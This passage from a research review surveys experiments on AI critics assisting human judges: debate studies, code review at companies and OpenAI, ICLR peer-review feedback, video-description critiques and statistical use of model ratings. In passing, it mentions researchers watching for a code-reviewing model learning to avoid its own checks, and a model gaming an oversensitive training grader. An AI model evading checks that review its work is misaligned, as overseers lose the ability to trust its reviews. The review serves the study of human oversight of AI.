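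The evidence is more consistent for giving judges selected quotations, which improved accuracy for story readers in 2022 and for fact checkers in 2025. Both successful debate studies also relied on them. Readers can interpret a quotation themselves even if they distrust whoever chose it, whereas a verdict helps only to the extent that they can tell when to believe it. Quotations can still mislead by omission, and all these tasks had a text or web page to quote from. Evidence for a verdict on a long proof or an experimental plan might take more expertise to interpret.

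Hearing an opposing side seems to help mainly when the alternative is a misleading adviser. Debate had a clear advantage over advisers who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In the tests where people already had quotations or a mostly reliable model, two-sided arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, although in the first study by Recchia and colleagues they did improve accuracy when the model was wrong. Debate could therefore be more useful for catching rare, serious errors than for raising average accuracy.

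Time limits do not fully explain when assistance helped. Arguments did not help readers who had 90 seconds or judges who had five minutes, and 20 minutes of research did not help people beat GPT-4. Game testers gained over 20 points while spending nine seconds on each screenshot, probably because agreeing with an AI that is usually right takes almost no time. Experiments need to report results separately for cases where the AI was wrong to show whether people did more than agree with it.

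## Model critiques in code review, peer review and data labeling, 2024 to 2026

Most participants in these experiments were judging unfamiliar material for a study. Professional reviewers often know the material better and can ignore a critic that wastes their time, but they also have deadlines and other work waiting. Model critiques lead professionals to change code or rewrite their comments, but it is much less clear that they save reviewers time. Few workplace studies have measured whether the critiques improve reviewers' decisions.

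### Programmers who start from a finished review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled experiment with 29 people who had worked as professional developers and had a median of ten years' programming experience. Participants reviewed Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted 48 problems, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors.

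The developers wrote a third of the 72 reviews from scratch. For another third, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit. For the rest, they started from a review that described every planted problem and nothing else. The researchers had written that starting review themselves but told the developers it was generated automatically.

| | From scratch | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from a complete list |
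|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Mean time (minutes) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Median time (minutes) | 37 | 42 | 50 |

GPT-4's reviews made the final reviews longer without helping developers find more of the planted problems. GPT-4's reviews already covered 42% of those problems on average, and the developers added few that GPT-4 had missed. Of the 8.8 problems listed in an average GPT-4 review, developers kept 7.1 and added about 4.7 of their own, compared with the 7.7 they found when they worked from scratch. Their comments also clustered on the lines that GPT-4 had pointed to. OpenAI's 2024 reviewers also rarely added comments to CriticGPT's, but this experiment shows in addition how much more widely people search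 without a list.

Two outside developers rated the severity of each problem from 1 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the planted problems, 1.8 for the other problems that people found, and 1.6 for the other problems that GPT-4 found. One bug that GPT-4 missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for base 16.

None of the differences in time was statistically significant. The experiment had only 24 reviews per condition, and 13 of the 72 time measurements were discarded as errors, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Still, even a complete and correct list did not make people noticeably faster. They had to read each comment and check it against the code, and they could not know that the list was complete.

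Tufano and colleagues recommended that reviewers inspect the code themselves before reading the automated review. This should preserve the wider search of the code, but they acknowledged that it would not save time.

### Review times inside companies

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. Companies record when each pull request opens and closes, so they can measure the effect of a critic on thousands of real reviews. These records are less useful for measuring human effort, because a pull request may sit unread for most of the time it is open.

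*DeputyDev* (2025) has the most favorable result. The developers of an AI review assistant tested it with over 200 engineers and reported that it significantly reduced review time in a controlled comparison. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) gives the reductions as 23% per pull request and 40% per line of code. A controlled comparison is better evidence than most vendors offer, but the developers had an interest in the outcome, and a faster review is an improvement only if it catches as many problems.

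*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that pull requests took longer to close after Beko, a maker of home appliances, introduced a review bot. The average time rose from five hours and 52 minutes to eight hours and 20 minutes, or 42%. In one project, the average fell from about six hours to three, while in another it rose from about three hours to nearly five. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company could have contributed. Pull requests may also have stayed open longer because programmers were fixing more problems, which could be worth the extra time.

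*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports two randomized trials that measured reviewers' attention more directly. The AI suggested fixes for problems raised in review comments rather than writing critiques itself. When reviewers could see the suggestions, they spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, even though nobody asked them to act on the suggestions. The slowdown disappeared in the second trial, where the code's author could see the suggestions but they were collapsed on the reviewer's screen.

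It may therefore be better to give critiques to authors than to reviewers. At Beko, programmers made 88 sets of changes after the bot commented but before a human reviewer did. If those changes were sound, the reviewer had fewer problems to find and did not have to read the bot's comments about them.

Companies often report the share of comments that programmers act on, which at Beko was 73.8%. This is useful evidence that a bot's comments are not mostly noise. However, *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem are different outcomes. A programmer may also accept a trivial suggestion because that is quicker than arguing with it. The share of comments acted on also does not measure how many serious bugs the bot missed.

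### OpenAI's code reviewer in daily use

OpenAI's code reviewer, part of its coding agent Codex, is the largest deployment with a detailed public account. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside OpenAI. Unlike CriticGPT, it can look through the whole project and run code. Trębacz and colleagues found that these abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

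They deliberately gave up some thoroughness, because programmers stop using a tool that interrupts them too often. They wanted comments that maximize:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In a hypothetical example, checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment about a bug that would waste five hours if missed is worth making if it has more than about a 5% chance of being right. For a flaw that would waste only 30 minutes, the chance must be above 43%. If the comment about the five-hour bug takes an hour to check, its threshold rises to 21%.

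In a talk about Codex's code reviewer, Trębacz described several occasions when a comment on her own code had looked wrong and she found that it was right only after an hour of investigation. OpenAI had also hired very experienced engineers to assess the reviewer, and they too found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they did not maintain the code. This weakens the earlier assumption that a reported bug is easy to confirm. Even when a comment identifies the exact line, whether it is correct can depend on how the rest of a large program behaves.

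Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and after 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex. The lower rate could mean that the comments were less accurate or that people cared less about code they had not written. In a separate test with known problems, the reviewer's performance also fell faster on model-written code when the reviewer had less computing power. As in the 2022 summary experiment, the same underlying model both writes and reviews, and Trębacz and colleagues were watching for signs that it was learning to avoid its own checks.

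They also reported that fewer merged pull requests needed bug fixes afterward, but gave no figures for this and no review times. Trębacz said that some people had started to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe, which is a familiar form of over-reliance. The account is good evidence that professionals find many of a critic's comments worth acting on. But it has no comparison with programmers working without the reviewer, so it cannot show how much human time the system saved.

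### When code arrives faster than people can review it

Reviewers can end up with more work even if critics shorten each review, because models also help people write more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a mid-sized software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

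The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer therefore roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by changing who did the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
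| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

These percentages understate the change, because the total was growing too. If they all start from the early-2025 level, there were later about 310 pull requests for every 100 at the start. The number that received a written human comment would have risen from 39 to about 65, so people would have been doing more substantive reviewing. But the number that no person reviewed would have risen from 11 to about 99.

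The median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Individual reviews did not get faster either. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

Code quality did not clearly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature shortly after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss unnoticed bugs and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, an unusually enthusiastic adopter, and did not randomly assign developers to use AI.

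The company saved human time by using AI to replace some human review rather than to assist it, so people looked at less of the code. Stable quality would suggest either that the AI reviewers were adequate substitutes or that many of the earlier human reviews caught little. Neither would show that people judge code better with an AI critic than without one.

Other evidence suggests the pressure is widespread. Most respondents to a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said that AI-written pull requests had increased the volume they had to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which included interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, describes fatigue, reviews that become shallow or do not happen, and a dispute about whether people should review code at all. The software company StrongDM had instructed its agents that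 people must not review the code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that in open-source AI projects, about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use still received a human review, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when contributors were weighted equally. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the human review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. Much of the decline in human review may therefore come from a few people who submit a lot of code.

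### Feedback for the reviewers of scientific papers

Peer review is also short of human attention. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, rose by 61% in 2025. In the largest randomized trial of model feedback to expert evaluators, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) gave feedback to reviewers who had written 18,946 of the conference's 44,831 reviews.

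The critic commented on the review, not the paper. It looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. For example, one reviewer had asked how a method performed on the Llama model. After feedback that the paper seemed to include results for a version of Llama, the reviewer asked about a newer version and a particular dataset.

An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system sent it and the paper through a chain of five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two wrote feedback independently, a third combined it, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty suggestions, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Automatic tests then blocked feedback that did not meet basic standards. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review. Reviewers typically received three or four suggestions, which they were free to ignore.

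The researchers assigned papers at random to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the feedback from revisions that reviewers would have made anyway:

| | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews revised | 9.4% | 26.6% of those that received feedback |
| Average increase in review length | 7 words | 21 words |
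| Reviewers who changed a score before authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Average length of authors' replies | 807 words | 855 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The feedback led roughly one reviewer in six to make a revision they would not otherwise have made. The differences in acceptance rates and in how far average scores moved were not statistically significant. Slightly more reviewers in the feedback group changed a score.

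Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The 100 reviews all came from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Most reviewers who received feedback changed nothing, and reviewers adopted fewer than a fifth of all suggestions. The result therefore shows that reviews usually improve when the reviewer takes the advice seriously, but it doesn't measure the average effect of offering advice.

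It is also unclear whether the reviewers judged the papers more accurately. No one knows which papers deserved acceptance, so unchanged decisions could mean that the feedback did not matter or that the decisions were already reasonable. Suggestions about misunderstandings of the paper were the most likely to correct a mistaken verdict, but they were rare, and most suggestions asked reviewers to be more specific. To prevent invented claims, the researchers let the system say that a reviewer was mistaken only if it was certain and could quote the relevant passage.

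The trial made more work for everyone involved, though it was not designed to save time. Reviewers had additional comments to read, and those who revised their reviews after feedback added an average of 80 words. Authors then wrote longer replies, and reviewers' answers to those replies were also about 5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of greater engagement, which is plausible.

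A model can also write the critique of a paper for people to check. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, tried this with one borderline paper, four human supervisors and one area chair, the person who weighs the reviews. All four supervisors said checking the critique was easier than ordinary reviewing, and two chose to consult the paper itself. With a sample this small, the trial shows only that the procedure can be carried out.

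### Critics in the training of models

OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to use critics in collecting human judgements, but little is public about how it has done so since. The company has described how its deployed code reviewer performs, but programmers who respond to the reviewer's comments are fixing bugs, not labeling data for a reward model.

Trębacz and colleagues wrote that when OpenAI trains models to write code, it relies on automated checks that run without a human evaluator to catch as many potential mistakes as possible. False alarms matter less in this setting because no person has to investigate each one. The checks can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real code would not have. For these reasons, the researchers argued that the grader used in training should be separate from the critic that people see. If a model learned to satisfy an oversensitive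 grader, it might write overly cautious code.

OpenAI also used a model instead of people to grade reproductions of research papers. Such graders save human time, but using them is not evidence that people judge better, because people no longer make the judgments.

### Letting people criticize and models rewrite

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual roles by having trained people critique a model's detailed descriptions of short video clips. The model then rewrote each description, and the person refined the critique if the result was still wrong. In one case, the model wrote that an aircraft was flying from left to right and producing a large cloud. The annotator pointed out that the aircraft was flying from right to left and that the cloud had already been there.

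Before this stage, people had labeled features of each clip, such as the camera angle, to guide the model's first draft. About 95% of the descriptions needed only one round of criticism. The final descriptions of each clip averaged 405 words in total, and the critiques averaged about 220.

The process took about 15 minutes per clip, the same time crowdworkers took to write descriptions from scratch, but the crowdworkers' descriptions averaged only 110 words. The project's own annotators rated the final descriptions 5.0 out of 5, the model's first drafts 3.9 and the crowdworkers' descriptions 3.2. This suggests a large improvement in quality for the same time, but the crowdworkers were untrained and had minimal instructions, while the people writing critiques had passed a series of exams and received 1.5 to 3 months of paid training. The 15 minutes also appear to exclude the earlier labeling,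 done on a separate platform. A fairer test would have the people who wrote critiques also write some descriptions from scratch.

The project's more important contribution may be a test of something OpenAI had only assumed, that better human judgements lead to better models. Cen and colleagues trained versions of a model on critiques of different quality. To produce the worse ones, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the human critiques by adding errors, leaving out corrections or removing the explanation of how to fix a problem. They then measured how closely the model's descriptions matched the wording of the experts' versions, and how often it scored a final description above the flawed first draft:

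| Critiques used for training | Match with experts' wording (higher is better) | Better description identified |
|---|---|---|
| Human, with a second person checking | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Human, without the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Human, with the suggested fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Human, with some corrections left out | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Human, with errors added | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% |

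With errors added to the critiques, the model did no better at identifying the better description than the 50% expected from guessing. The errors were artificial and may have been more severe than the mistakes evaluators normally make. The second row is more realistic because it uses the critiques as people first wrote them. Having another person check them raised the model's accuracy by nearly 17 percentage points, which supports OpenAI's assumption, at least for video descriptions. The gain also indicates that the checking was worth the extra human time.

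Gemini's critiques were poor training material even though it was given the videos. The project therefore used a model to spare people the writing but relied on them to find the flaws. The researchers suggested that stronger critic models could help annotators in future, which would bring the method closer to the one OpenAI had tried on summaries.

### How many human ratings are still needed

Model ratings can also reduce the number of human ratings without eliminating them. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) objected to the common practice of checking that a model agrees with people on a small sample and then relying on the model alone. Average agreement can hide large differences between questions. In one study Kim cites, agreement between experts and models about 21 aspects of empathic communication ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

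Kim's alternative is to have a model rate every answer and people rate a random subset. The human ratings are then used to correct the average of the model's ratings. If the model gives 2,000 answers an average of 4.2 and people rate the subset 0.3 points lower than the model does, the corrected average is 3.9. Because the subset is random, the correction works even if the model is a poor judge, but it then requires more human ratings.

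In the simplest case, the formula for the number of human ratings still needed, n, can be written as:

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

Here n* is the number of human ratings needed without the model, N is the number of answers the model rates, and R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings can predict. If a study would normally need 200 human ratings, R² is 0.7, and the model rates 2,000 answers, then about 65 human ratings give an equally precise average. At 50 minutes per rating, the median for OpenAI's code reviews in 2024, this would cut the human work from about 167 hours to 54.

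More model ratings bring diminishing returns. In this example, the evaluator needs at least 60 human ratings, however many answers the model rates. If R² were 0.1, the minimum would be 180, and the model would hardly be worth using. Collecting more of the human ratings where the model is less reliable can reduce the number needed, but by at most about 13% in Kim's calculations.

These are calculations, and Kim did not test the method in a working evaluation project. The method requires a preliminary study to estimate R², and if that estimate is too high, too few human ratings will be collected. Because the method estimates an average over many answers, it is suited to comparing two models but cannot determine whether a particular answer is sound. It also treats human ratings as the correct standard. If evaluators tend to overlook a certain kind of error, the average of 65 ratings will be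 just as overly favorable as the average of 200.
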